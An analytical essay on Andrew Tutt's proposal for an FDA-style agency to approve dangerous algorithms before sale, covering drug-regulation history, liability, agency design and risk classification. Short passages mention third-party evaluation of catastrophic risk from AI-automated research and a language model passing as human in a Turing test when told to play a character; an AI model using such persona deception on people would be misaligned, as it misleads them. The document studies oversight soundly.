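# Andrew Tutt's Proposal for an FDA for Algorithms

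## Andrew Tutt and his case for approving algorithms before sale

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a US federal agency to decide whether the most complex and dangerous algorithms may go on sale. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies may sell them, a requirement regulators call pre-market approval. Under Tutt's plan, a developer would have to show that such an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Tutt had in mind programs that drive cars, assist in surgery or keep a power grid running. Most software would not need the agency's approval, including programs that recommend films, which do little damage when they fail.

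When the article appeared in the *Administrative Law Review*, Tutt was an attorney-adviser in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the President and federal agencies on the law, but he wrote it in a personal capacity. He later joined the law firm Arnold & Porter as an appellate lawyer and has won four cases in the Supreme Court. One of them, *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), prevents states from using sovereign immunity, which usually protects them from lawsuits, to block claims under a federal law that protects the jobs of people who serve in the military. The firm's profile calls the article "a foundational work" on algorithmic regulation, though praise from an employer is weak evidence. Even opponents of the idea start from Tutt's proposal. For example, *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?* (O'Brien, 2022) opens with it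 and argues against a new agency. The article remains the main source for Tutt's views on regulating AI.

A first draft of Tutt's article dates from 15 March 2016, about two weeks before a Yale Law School conference called "Unlocking the Black Box". The Yale Information Society Project's *Call for Abstracts* invited work on algorithms in medicine, finance, journalism and law, and criticised inaccurate data, biased models and secrecy. Frank Pasquale (2016), a law professor and one of the organisers, wrote in *The Emerging Law of Algorithms, Robots, and Predictive Analytics* about computer systems that had repeatedly failed to respect due process and anti-discrimination norms. In the printed article, Tutt thanks Pasquale and the conference's participants. He shares their worry about opacity but treats it largely as a problem of product safety.

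A differently worded abstract of *An FDA for Algorithms*, probably from the draft, says the agency "should have three powers". It should classify algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, keep them off the market until trials have proved them safe and effective, and impose disclosure requirements and limits on use. The printed article keeps all three powers but mostly presents them as things an agency *could* do, with mandatory approval among the strictest options.

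Tutt came to the subject through the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In 2012 Google commissioned a white paper arguing that its search results were fully protected speech, beyond the reach of antitrust law. Tutt, then a law student at Yale, objected in *Software Speech* that if all information counts as speech, the government can never regulate any software. He argued that courts should instead ask what it means to society to treat a given category of program as speech. Under this test, video games would qualify. Operating systems, word processors and search engines probably would not, although he thought judges should examine rules for them a little more closely than ordinary regulation. A second article, *The New Speech* (2013), considered whether the government could make search engines and social networks reveal how they rank what people see. The 2017 article does not address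 the First Amendment, but an agency that can block a program's release needs some account of when software counts as speech, because American courts are especially hostile to rules that stop speech before publication.

### Algorithms that programmers write and algorithms that learn

Tutt's technical premise is that the way people make software has changed. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can execute. Ordinarily, a programmer writes the instructions, anticipates what they will produce, and can trace the fault when something goes wrong. A machine-learning algorithm derives its own rules from data. Tutt explains that its programmer asks how to make it good at *learning* a task rather than how to make it good at the task itself.

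Tutt's main example is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined its possible moves, the possible replies, and so on, about six to eight moves ahead. It could not play every line out to the end of the game, so it had to score unfinished positions. IBM's programmers built the scoring formula from more than 8,000 "features", properties of a position that count for or against a player, and created or tuned the large majority of the features and their weights by hand. Tutt compares the result to a Swiss watch, whose designers set out to build a watch and then made every part.

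A basic spam filter is halfway between the two methods. People choose the features, such as the words in the subject line and the names of attachments, and label many emails as spam or not. The algorithm then calculates how much weight to give each feature.

Giraffe, a chess program that Matthew Lai described in 2015, went further and found its own features. It learned by playing against itself for 72 hours on one machine with two ten-core processors. Tutt quotes Lai's claim that the result performed "at least comparably to the best expert-designed counterparts". Tutt also describes a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, the score and the list of permitted moves. It did better than earlier game-specific programs on six of seven games, and better than expert humans on three. Tutt presented learned features in 2017 as the direction software was heading, and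 they are now the normal way to build an AI system.

Giraffe, unlike Deep Blue, has no list of considerations that a person chose for a reason. An engineer can read every number in the program and still not know what any of them is for. This is a real loss, but the chess comparison supports only part of Tutt's conclusion. Nobody at IBM could have predicted Deep Blue's move in a new position without running it, since anyone who could would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. But hand-tuning did let them trace a move afterwards to the scores behind it. Tutt concedes in a footnote that any algorithm can become too complex to predict effectively. So learning mainly makes outputs harder to explain, and it makes them harder to predict in cases where an older program would have been simple enough to follow.

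### Predictability and explainability

Tutt distinguishes between an algorithm's predictability, which is how easy it is to say in advance what it will output, and its explainability, which is how easy it is to say afterwards why it gave that output. An algorithm with low predictability may be more dangerous than anyone knows. When explainability is low, nobody can be sure how to correct a bad result, and it may be unclear whether the result was an error. Suppose a self-driving car is programmed to accept one death in order to prevent several, and it kills a pedestrian. Investigators would need to find out whether the car had followed that rule or malfunctioned.

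Tutt treats two failures as early examples of a kind he expects to become common. In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two of the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* In the category "U.S. Cities", the contestants had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Both humans correctly answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto.

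IBM's engineers had several possible explanations. Watson gave little weight to category titles, which are often a poor guide to the answer. It may also have mattered that there are places called Toronto in the United States and that the Canadian city has a team in baseball's American League. Or Watson may have failed to link the names of Chicago's airports to the war. Tutt writes that the engineers did not really know which explanation was right and had no ready-made way to teach Watson to avoid the same mistake. They were pleased, however, that Watson had very low confidence in its answer. This makes the example less alarming, because a hospital could require a system to pass a case to a doctor whenever its confidence fell below a set level. That rule would work even if nobody understood the mistake, though a confident error would be much harder to guard against.

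The other case was fatal. In 2016 a driver died while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after a tractor-trailer turned left in front of the car and the car did not brake. When Tutt wrote, there were at least four candidate explanations:

- The radar and camera had failed to detect the trailer.
- The image-recognition software could not tell its white side from a bright sky.
- The system had detected an object but dismissed it as an overpass or an overhead sign.
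- The system had recognised the danger and could not stop in time.

Each would need a different fix, which is why explainability matters to regulators as well as engineers. Tutt admits that the algorithms may not have failed. The crash is therefore good evidence that people can struggle to explain such an event, but it is weak evidence that learned software causes them. Two incidents also cannot establish that failures of this sort are "destined to become commonplace", as Tutt predicts. His prediction depends on the technical premise that these systems behave probabilistically and that their behaviour emerges from training without anyone specifying it.

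Both difficulties existed before computers. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug could treat erectile dysfunction, and Rogaine was first sold as a treatment for high blood pressure, before anyone learned that it could regrow hair. The body's chemistry is too complicated for a company to work out a drug's effects beforehand, and sometimes nobody can explain them afterward. People are also hard to predict, but Tutt points out that they evolved to understand one another, not algorithms.

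### The argument from the FDA's history

The FDA can judge whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated use even if nobody knows exactly how it works. It relies on the results of controlled trials, in which the company compares patients who take the drug with patients who do not. Tutt wants a similar procedure for opaque algorithms. Drug companies also have a strong reason to produce this evidence, since they cannot sell a drug without it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the technology industry, contrasts this with AI, where rich companies often treat fines as a routine annual expense.

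Tutt expects readers to object that it is too soon for such an agency, that algorithms do not need one, and that regulation is harmful in principle. He replies that algorithms develop so fast that "too soon" may quickly become "too late". He argues that they need federal oversight because they are at once opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous. He also considers some form of regulation inevitable, so he sees the choice as between a slow, piecemeal kind and a comprehensive kind that looks ahead.

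These replies are weak. Rapid change is a reason to prepare early, but it also makes an early rule more likely to be wrong. The answer to the last objection compares the worst case of fragmented regulation with the best case of a central agency. Tutt does not rely heavily on these replies, and says that "a page of history" is a better answer than a volume of logic.

Congress passed the Food and Drug Act in 1906 because adulterated and misbranded food and medicine were making people seriously ill across the country. The act set minimum standards of purity and labelling, but anyone could still sell any non-narcotic drug to anyone, and homemade remedies were exempt unless they contained narcotics or one of a few listed poisons.

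In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer wanted to make sulfanilamide, an effective but foul-tasting antibacterial drug, easier for children to swallow. It mixed the drug with diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical common in antifreeze, and did not test the mixture for toxicity in people or animals. The FDA already knew the chemical was a deadly poison. As deaths mounted, the company tried to recall the product informally without telling anyone why. More than a hundred people died, many of them children, before the FDA could track down and destroy the rest. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* notes that basic safety tests would have revealed the danger. In 1938 Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

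Thalidomide exposed gaps in that power. Companies in other countries had sold the drug since the 1950s as a sedative with few side effects, and in the autumn of 1960 an American manufacturer asked the FDA for permission to market it. The manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses. The 1938 Act allowed this because it did not specify what tests a company had to run, and it let doctors give new drugs to any number of patients as long as they called it an experiment. The FDA held the application back for a year because the claims for the drug did not match even the cursory animal tests. During that year it became clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Thousands of affected children were born around the world, but only a handful in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to show safety and efficacy in strictly controlled trials, with safeguards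 for participants.

Tutt sees a steady pattern in which a health crisis frightens the public, and the public then gives the FDA more power to check drugs before they reach the market. If algorithms are likely to follow this pattern, the country could create an agency for them now and avoid the disaster.

This is a plausible account of how approval powers come about, but it does not establish that they suit software. Tutt also needs the claim that complex drugs "are similar to black-box algorithms", which AI Now Institute quotes in its survey of who has called for an "FDA for AI". Critics of the drug comparison dispute this similarity. In all three episodes, Congress acted after people had been hurt. Tutt offers no case in which it created such powers before a crisis, so although the record makes early action attractive, it also makes it look unlikely.

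The two drug disasters support Tutt's case to different degrees. Sulfanilamide killed people through a known poison that one simple test would have caught, whereas Tutt worries about algorithms whose failures nobody can easily foresee. Thalidomide is the closer parallel, and the power to withhold approval did protect most Americans from it. But the year's delay helped because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug, and their children's injuries revealed what the manufacturer's tests had not. An agency for algorithms could not count on other countries to discover the danger first, so it would need trials close enough to real use to reveal rare failures before sale.

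## Choosing who should regulate: courts, states, existing agencies or a new one

Someone would have to require those trials, but not necessarily a new agency. The United States already controls dangerous products through lawsuits, state laws and federal agencies that each cover one field, such as cars, aircraft or medicine. Tutt argues that all of these would handle complex algorithms badly.

### Lawsuits after the harm

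Under tort law, people who suffer harm can sue for compensation. The prospect of paying also makes companies careful, and nobody has to predict which products will be dangerous. Courts have coped with new machines before, most notably the car, by adapting old rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a proposed federal bill, calls tort law "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to fast-changing AI.

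Tutt expects algorithms to create three problems for this system. One is that fault will be hard to measure, because courts have no agreed idea of what makes a program careless, though they have a workable one for drivers. As with the self-driving car that kills one person to save several, a court may be unable to tell whether a program malfunctioned or worked as intended.

It is also hard to trace a harm to a fault in the algorithm. Tutt imagines a company whose machine-learning program for screening job applicants discriminates by race, gender or sexual orientation. The cause may be a programmer's typing error, badly designed training, faulty data, data that reflects discrimination in the wider society, or chance. Tutt thinks tracing the discrimination to a problem with the algorithm "could be nearly impossible".

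Finally, courts would have to divide blame among the people involved. One company may give away code that strangers copy, alter and use in ways its author did not foresee. Another may sell only training data, which works well for some purposes and badly for others. A third may sell a stock-trading service in which a human has to confirm every trade the algorithm proposes.

Courts could handle the hiring example more easily than Tutt suggests, because American employment law does not always require applicants to show why a test excludes them. Federal guidelines, which Tutt cites later in the article, generally treat a test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. The employer may then have to justify the test whatever caused the gap, though the cause still matters to the engineer who has to repair the program.

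Legislators have since proposed ways around the other two difficulties. A bill in the New York State Senate would compare a model's conduct with the care the law expects of a human doing the same task. The *AI LEAD Act*, a federal bill of 2025, has separate liability rules for developers and for deployers, the businesses that put a system to use. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a state bill that would make developers pay for catastrophes their most capable models cause, even if the victims cannot prove negligence or a defect. Someone would still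 have to show that the system caused the injury. A legislature could therefore reduce the problems of fault and blame without creating an agency, but tracing harm is mostly a problem of evidence.

Tutt has a better argument about timing, which he adapts from *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). In that article Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed that a government agency should approve new financial products before firms could sell them. They named three conditions that favour a safety agency over markets and lawsuits:

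- People need expertise to understand how the product can fail.
- Feedback about defects is slow or uncertain.
- A failure can do grave harm.

Tutt thinks dangerous algorithms meet all three. Few buyers can judge software that helps with surgery, though they can judge most products for themselves. An algorithm may do damage that appears only in the long term, or fail very rarely but disastrously, so lawsuits and bad publicity would correct it too late. A program that runs a power grid can hurt many people at once.

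Many algorithms meet only some of these conditions. A bad hiring program may go unnoticed for years but does not kill anyone. Self-driving cars can kill, but crashes are hard to miss, so feedback comes fairly quickly. Applied strictly, the test supports requiring approval for only a small group of products, consistent with Tutt's view that most algorithms should escape federal scrutiny.

The threat of lawsuits can also influence a company before anyone is hurt. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But that incentive is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a billion dollars in damages would bankrupt it, the prospect of owing a hundred billion gives it little more reason to be careful. Approval before sale therefore has its clearest advantage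 over tort law when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay.

### Fifty sets of state rules

States could write their own rules for algorithms or leave the matter to their courts. This would let them experiment. Other states could copy a good rule, and a bad one would do damage in only one state. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011. According to Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), a white paper by the law professor Ryan Calo, legislators defined "autonomous vehicles" so broadly that the law would have imposed heavy obligations on cars already on sale, such as those with automatic crash-avoidance braking. They had to repeal the law and pass a new definition. Calo blames a lack of expertise, but the same mistake by a federal agency would have applied to the whole country.

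Tutt also considers a criticism of federal agencies that Stephen Breyer, the future Supreme Court justice, made in 1993. Breyer thought agencies pursued their missions without enough attention to side effects, focused on whichever risks were politically prominent, and treated similar risks differently. State legislatures, which have to weigh many priorities at once, might do better. Tutt replies that Breyer's own remedy was to give federal agencies more expertise and insulation from politics, and that a well-designed agency could have both. He expects state judges to adapt the law slowly and unevenly. He adds that state legislatures are at least as prone as federal agencies to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

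Tutt objects to state regulation mainly on practical grounds. Software crosses state lines, and he predicts a "checkerboard" of standards that would stifle innovation more than promote it. Much of that patchwork now exists. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* reports that legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states in 2025 and enacted about 100 measures in 38 of them. These counts don't show whether the laws conflict or have slowed innovation.

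A national standard would spare companies this variety only if it came with preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Tutt expects developers to want preemption of lawsuits as well as of local rules, and counts this as a point in favour of a federal agency. He does not say how broad the preemption should be, though broad preemption could leave a person injured by an approved algorithm with nobody to sue.

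### Leaving it to the agencies that already exist

The federal government could also act through existing agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) would regulate self-driving cars, the Federal Aviation Administration would regulate drones, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, might regulate the internet. On this view, an algorithm is one component of a product, so people who understand cars should judge the algorithms in cars. Companies would also avoid answering to two regulators for one product.

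Tutt objects that the same learning algorithm could one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and two agencies might then set different rules for it. An agency that learned something useful about one algorithm would also have no ready way to pass it on. Calo describes an earlier case in which Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for electronic causes. NHTSA, part of the department, lacked the expertise to examine the software, so it asked NASA, which cleared the software in February 2011. Calo doubts that NASA can keep interrupting its work to inspect cars. Still, NHTSA got its answer by borrowing engineers, which is better evidence for a shared pool of experts than for a new power to ban products.

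Tutt supports his claim that scattered agencies will not act by citing *Making Credit Safer* (2008), in which the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren argued for the agency that became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation to use it, since their main mission was to keep banks profitable, while the FTC was motivated but lacked the authority. Bar-Gill and Warren wanted a single agency to have both.

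Tutt writes that this argument applies "with similar vigor" to algorithms, but the comparison is loose. NHTSA's main mission is to make cars safer, so it has no obvious conflict like the one the bank regulators had. Tutt mentions in a footnote that NHTSA had just published guidance on self-driving cars and might ask Congress for power to approve the technology before it went on the road. The agency was motivated and wanted more authority, but it may have lacked technical skill. Tutt's argument is stronger when he asks how NHTSA would acquire that skill.

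### Expertise and capture

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson raised two objections to a single agency in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (R Street Institute, 2023). The first is that deciding how to regulate a use of AI takes knowledge of the field as well as the technology, and dozens of agencies already know their fields. The risks in policing or transport, for example, are quite unlike those in music or gaming. Thierer and Chilson accept that there may be some advantage in collecting AI's common core of technical knowledge. Their second objection is that a regulator with power over every use of AI would be a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. They would instead look for serious risks that current rules miss and first try to fill the gaps through existing agencies.

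Thierer and Chilson's other objection is that industry could capture an AI agency. They think established AI companies would help write the first rules and benefit from those that raised their rivals' costs, which would constrain alternatives such as open-source models. They also say that regulators devoted to one industry run the highest risk of capture. That claim fits poorly with their own plan, which relies on bodies such as the Department of Transportation and the FDA, and with their complaint that an AI agency would regulate the entire economy.

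Tutt's article predates these objections but answers part of them. An agency that left most algorithms alone would be much smaller than a shadow legislature, and one employer could attract scarce technical talent more easily than ten agencies or fifty states could. The growth of general-purpose AI has also made it harder to regulate only by field, since a model that both drafts contracts and reads X-rays does not fit neatly within any existing agency's remit. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) discusses how to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications.

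Knowing how a model works does not determine how many errors are acceptable when it reads X-rays, so someone must decide. Tutt gives two incompatible accounts of who that would be. He first writes that a central agency would be valuable even if other agencies kept primary jurisdiction over particular technologies. A few pages later he says it must have "ultimate authority over algorithmic safety" for all products. In a dispute over a surgical robot, the FDA would have the final say under the first arrangement and the algorithm agency under the second.

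The same ambiguity weakens his reply on regulatory capture. He quotes the argument that two agencies with shared responsibility are harder to capture than one, but this works only if the second agency can stop something. He also borrows a point from Bar-Gill and Warren, that consumer groups can oppose a well-funded industry more easily at one federal regulator than in many state legislatures. He accepts that concentrating power risks capture, but thinks dividing it is more likely to lead to "incoherence and inaction." He has no answer to the worry about rivals' costs. Any approval process that requires expensive studies will be easier for a large company to survive than for a small one, even if every official is honest.

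### Three designs

A new agency would not need the power to forbid sales. Tutt acknowledges a debt to Calo, whose proposed Federal Robotics Commission would have begun as a small group of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would have funded basic research, brought together industry, government and academics, and advised other agencies, lawmakers and courts. Calo thought it would be "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement agency in 2014, but he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could regulate robotics later if the technology became as important as cars or broadcasting.

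Calo and Tutt also disagree about what to regulate. Calo chose robots because they act on the world physically, or at least directly, and courts treat a bodily injury very differently from a lost document. His examples nevertheless include stock-trading software. Tutt thinks regulation should focus on algorithms, because the change in how people make them created the problem.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed a system centred on tort law. Under his Artificial Intelligence Development Act, an agency would certify AI systems as safe, but developers could choose not to apply. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would generally have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability. Their liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them,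 and the defendants would then divide it among themselves. Scherer calls this "an indirect form of AI regulation". Tutt's article does not cite him, although Scherer posted a version of the paper online in May 2015.

Scherer's plan deals with two of Tutt's three difficulties. When an uncertified system causes harm, nobody has to measure fault, and the victims do not have to divide the blame. Both problems return once a system is certified, so a carelessly certified system would leave its victims worse off than an uncertified one. Like all liability rules, the plan is also weak against developers with few assets, who might accept the risk and sell an uncertified system anyway.

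| | Calo: Federal Robotics Commission | Scherer: Artificial Intelligence Development Act | Tutt: an FDA for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Robots and AI that act on the world | AI systems in commercial sale or use | The most opaque, complex and dangerous algorithms |
| Main power | Advice and research funding | Optional safety certificates | Standards, disclosure and approval before sale |
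| Role of tort law | Continues, with expert advice to courts | Supplies the reason to seek a certificate | Secondary; the agency could help to set liability standards |
| An unapproved system | No approval needed | Legal to sell, with strict joint and several liability | Illegal to sell if it is of a type that needs approval |

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, contained a version of Scherer's bargain. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some civil claims. Scherer proposed that a public agency do the certifying.

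### How independent could the agency be?

Tutt argued that regulating algorithms requires, among other things, political independence. His preferred model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had a single director whom the President could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. He thought this combined the speed of one decision-maker with the protection from removal that commission members traditionally had. The bureau could write rules, bring cases before its own judges and sue in court, and Tutt called it "remarkably nimble".

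The design was already in legal doubt when Tutt published. In *PHH v. CFPB* (2016), a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that a single director could not have this protection. Tutt noted in a footnote that an independent agency would need a commission instead if the decision survived. The full appeals court reversed the ruling in 2018, but the Supreme Court agreed with the panel in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), so Tutt's agency would need a commission to be independent.

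The President can now fire FTC commissioners over policy differences. In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the President must be able to remove the people who run the FTC because it uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and files lawsuits, all powers that Tutt wanted his agency to have.

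Roberts left room for a few exceptions. Congress may still be able to protect bodies that only investigate and inform, which might cover much of Calo's commission, though its research grants would be harder to fit under that exception. The Federal Reserve may also be different because of its roots in the early national banks, but an agency for algorithms would have no comparable history. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that, on the same day, the Court ruled narrowly against the administration for firing a Federal Reserve official without letting her argue her case.

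An agency does not need this kind of independence to approve products. The FDA has never had it, since the agency is part of a cabinet department and the President can dismiss its commissioner at will. Congress could still require Senate confirmation for the head of an algorithm agency, write the test for approval into law, and let companies challenge a refusal in court. Roberts adds that insulating an agency from the President often just makes it more subservient to Congress.

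Even so, Congress can no longer insulate the agency from politics, which was half of Tutt's answer to Breyer's complaints about federal agencies. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, pointed out that the President can now effectively use the rule-making and judging powers that Congress gave to independent agencies. A President could replace an official at an FDA for algorithms who refused to approve a favoured company's product, or who approved a rival's. Courts could review the decision afterwards, but a company that needs approval to sell anything may not be able to wait for a ruling.

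## Sorting algorithms and testing them before sale

The agency would first decide which algorithms to examine. Tutt suggests sorting them by how predictable, explainable and generally intelligent they are, and offers a "possible" scale with five types.

| Type | Nickname | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Entirely deterministic: the program only carries out predetermined instructions |
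| 1 | Grey Box | Not deterministic, but people can easily predict and explain the parts that are not |
| 2 | Black Box | Has emergent properties that make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively, by producing learning algorithms better than itself |

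Tutt would regulate only the "most opaque, complex, and dangerous types" and leave the rest alone.

### Opacity and danger

Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, liked the scale because it requires little computer science and he found it fairly easy to match each type with particular risks. He wrote that machine-learning algorithms typically belong in Type 2. That would put a program that recommends films in the same category as one that guides a surgical robot. A short, fully understood program that controls a hospital's drug pump is Type 0, although a mistake in it could kill a patient. Tutt also wanted the agency to consider potential for harm, but the scale doesn't measure it.

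The definitions of the lower types also wrongly equate determinism with simplicity. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A trained neural network can be deterministic, as long as nobody adds randomness, but its engineers may be unable to explain its outputs. A program that simulates rolling dice is usually not deterministic, but it is easy to understand. An agency that sorted programs by determinism would put the dice program in a higher type than the neural network.

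The Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, no longer works well as a way to identify Type 3 algorithms. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that a language model had passed. Their judges spent five minutes conversing with a person and a program, then guessed which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when they had not. The same model could therefore be Type 3 or Type 2 depending on its instructions. Passing also shows only that a program can imitate a person in conversation, which is poor evidence of whether it is sentient or dangerous.

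Tutt described Type 4 as a fear of futurists "looking twenty to forty years ahead" and thought it was probably a long way off. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. AI that speeds up human researchers does not meet Tutt's definition of Type 4, but his scale has no category for the stages in between. A company can also use a model for its own research long before selling it, so approval before sale could come too late.

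The FDA is now considering a different way to sort software. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers devices built on AI that generates text, images or other content. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence:

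- The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
- It directs someone to take an action.
- It acts under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

For example, software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart problem would rank below software that tells the patient to go to an emergency department, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The levels can be hard to separate, because a chatbot might begin with general information and then become more directive. The FDA is also asking whether software for patients is riskier than software for doctors, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer.

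This approach would rightly rank the drug pump above the film recommender, but it is still far from a working rule. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has not said how much evidence it would want for each combination of independence and severity, or how the combinations relate to its three existing classes of medical device. The FDA published its discussion paper only to collect comments, and MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

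An agency could use the FDA's two factors, severity and independence, to decide whether a product needs approval, and use opacity to decide how much testing it needs. Engineers can check a simple pump program line by line, but they may have to run an opaque one through thousands of cases.

### Standards for performance, design and liability

Once the agency had chosen which algorithms to regulate, it would need to say what counts as good enough. A performance standard is a measurable level of safety or accuracy that a product must reach, however its makers build it. Tutt gives three samples:

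- A self-driving car must be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence, and there must be fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance.
- The developer of a stock-trading program must use historical data to predict, with 95% confidence, how much its returns will vary, and must report this volatility to investors.
- A program that screens job applicants must not underrepresent any legally protected group among the applicants it favours by more than 20%, again with 95% confidence.

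The trading standard is in effect a disclosure rule. It sets no limit on risk, so a highly volatile program would meet it if the company described the volatility accurately. Historical data may also lack a crisis like the next one, and an investor's returns do not show how the program's trades affect everyone else in the market.

The hiring standard is looser than the federal guideline it is based on. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the program favours 60 of the men and 40 of the women. Women are half the applicants and 40% of the favoured group, a shortfall of exactly 20%, so the program narrowly meets Tutt's standard as he words it. But the guideline compares selection rates, and the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold. Choosing applicants by lottery would usually meet either test if the pool were large enough. The standard therefore checks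 for one kind of harm but not for whether the program can identify good employees, although Tutt wants products to be effective as well as safe.

The driving standard has a clearer purpose, but its units do not match. Tutt took the 2012 national death rate, 1.13 per 100 million miles, and applied it to the number of fatal accidents a car is involved in. An accident can kill several people, which makes the limit more lenient than it looks, but it can also involve several vehicles, which makes the limit stricter. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, illustrates the second problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. If an agency compared a company's per-car rate with the first figure, the cars would look twice as dangerous as they were.

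Design standards would govern how developers build an algorithm. Tutt wants the agency to find satisfactory measures of predictability and explainability and publish guidance on meeting them. He suggests that programmers could study a black-box algorithm to learn which hidden features make it effective, then build a more transparent one that performs as well. This would be most useful where failures are too rare for a performance test to catch. But Tutt gives no example of anyone doing this for a dangerous product. If the transparent version performed worse, the agency would have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for an explanation.

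Tutt also wants the agency to help develop standards for dividing liability among the people who write, adapt, distribute and use an algorithm, though he doesn't propose a division himself. The agency would consult open-source programmers, companies, customers and potential victims, then write flexible guidelines. These might help a judge who had no other starting point, but courts would not have to follow them unless Congress required it.

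### What companies would have to reveal

Tutt regards disclosure as less restrictive than approval, because a company could still release whatever it liked. He borrows Pasquale's idea that disclosure can be cursory or thorough, made to a few outside experts or to the public, and immediate or delayed for years.

The lightest disclosure rule would have an outside organisation certify a program's code or training data, and the company would keep its trade secrets. A stronger rule would require companies to describe plainly how the algorithm works, how effective it is and which errors it is most likely to make, much as they describe their business to investors. The strictest would make them reveal technical details, and might override state trade secret laws. Tutt acknowledges in a footnote that Posner and Weyl, whose plan for approving financial products he partly follows, call disclosure a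 "notoriously weak" form of regulation. A passenger who reads that a car sometimes misjudges lorries can do little except refuse to get in, and other people on the road have no such choice.

Disclosure to experts is more promising. Anthropic let METR see unpublished material behind a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outsiders can therefore examine secret evidence and still disagree in public. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, and METR had no power to stop a release. Readers also have to take some of the experts' reasoning on trust, because they cannot see the unpublished material.

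The FDA is considering a similar arrangement for medical devices. Arnold & Porter describe a voluntary "master file" in which the developer of a general-purpose model would give the agency confidential information about the model. Companies that built devices on the model could then refer to the file in their own applications. This would help a small company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool but cannot inspect the model it rents. But the developer could refuse to provide a file, which is a reason to give Tutt's agency the power to demand one.

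### The approval procedure

If the agency chose to require approval, a company would have to provide evidence that an algorithm was safe before selling it for a covered use. The agency would work with the company to design studies to test whether the algorithm met the performance standard. A self-driving car, for instance, might have to be as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012. Tutt does not say how long the agency could take, who would pay for the studies or how a company could appeal.

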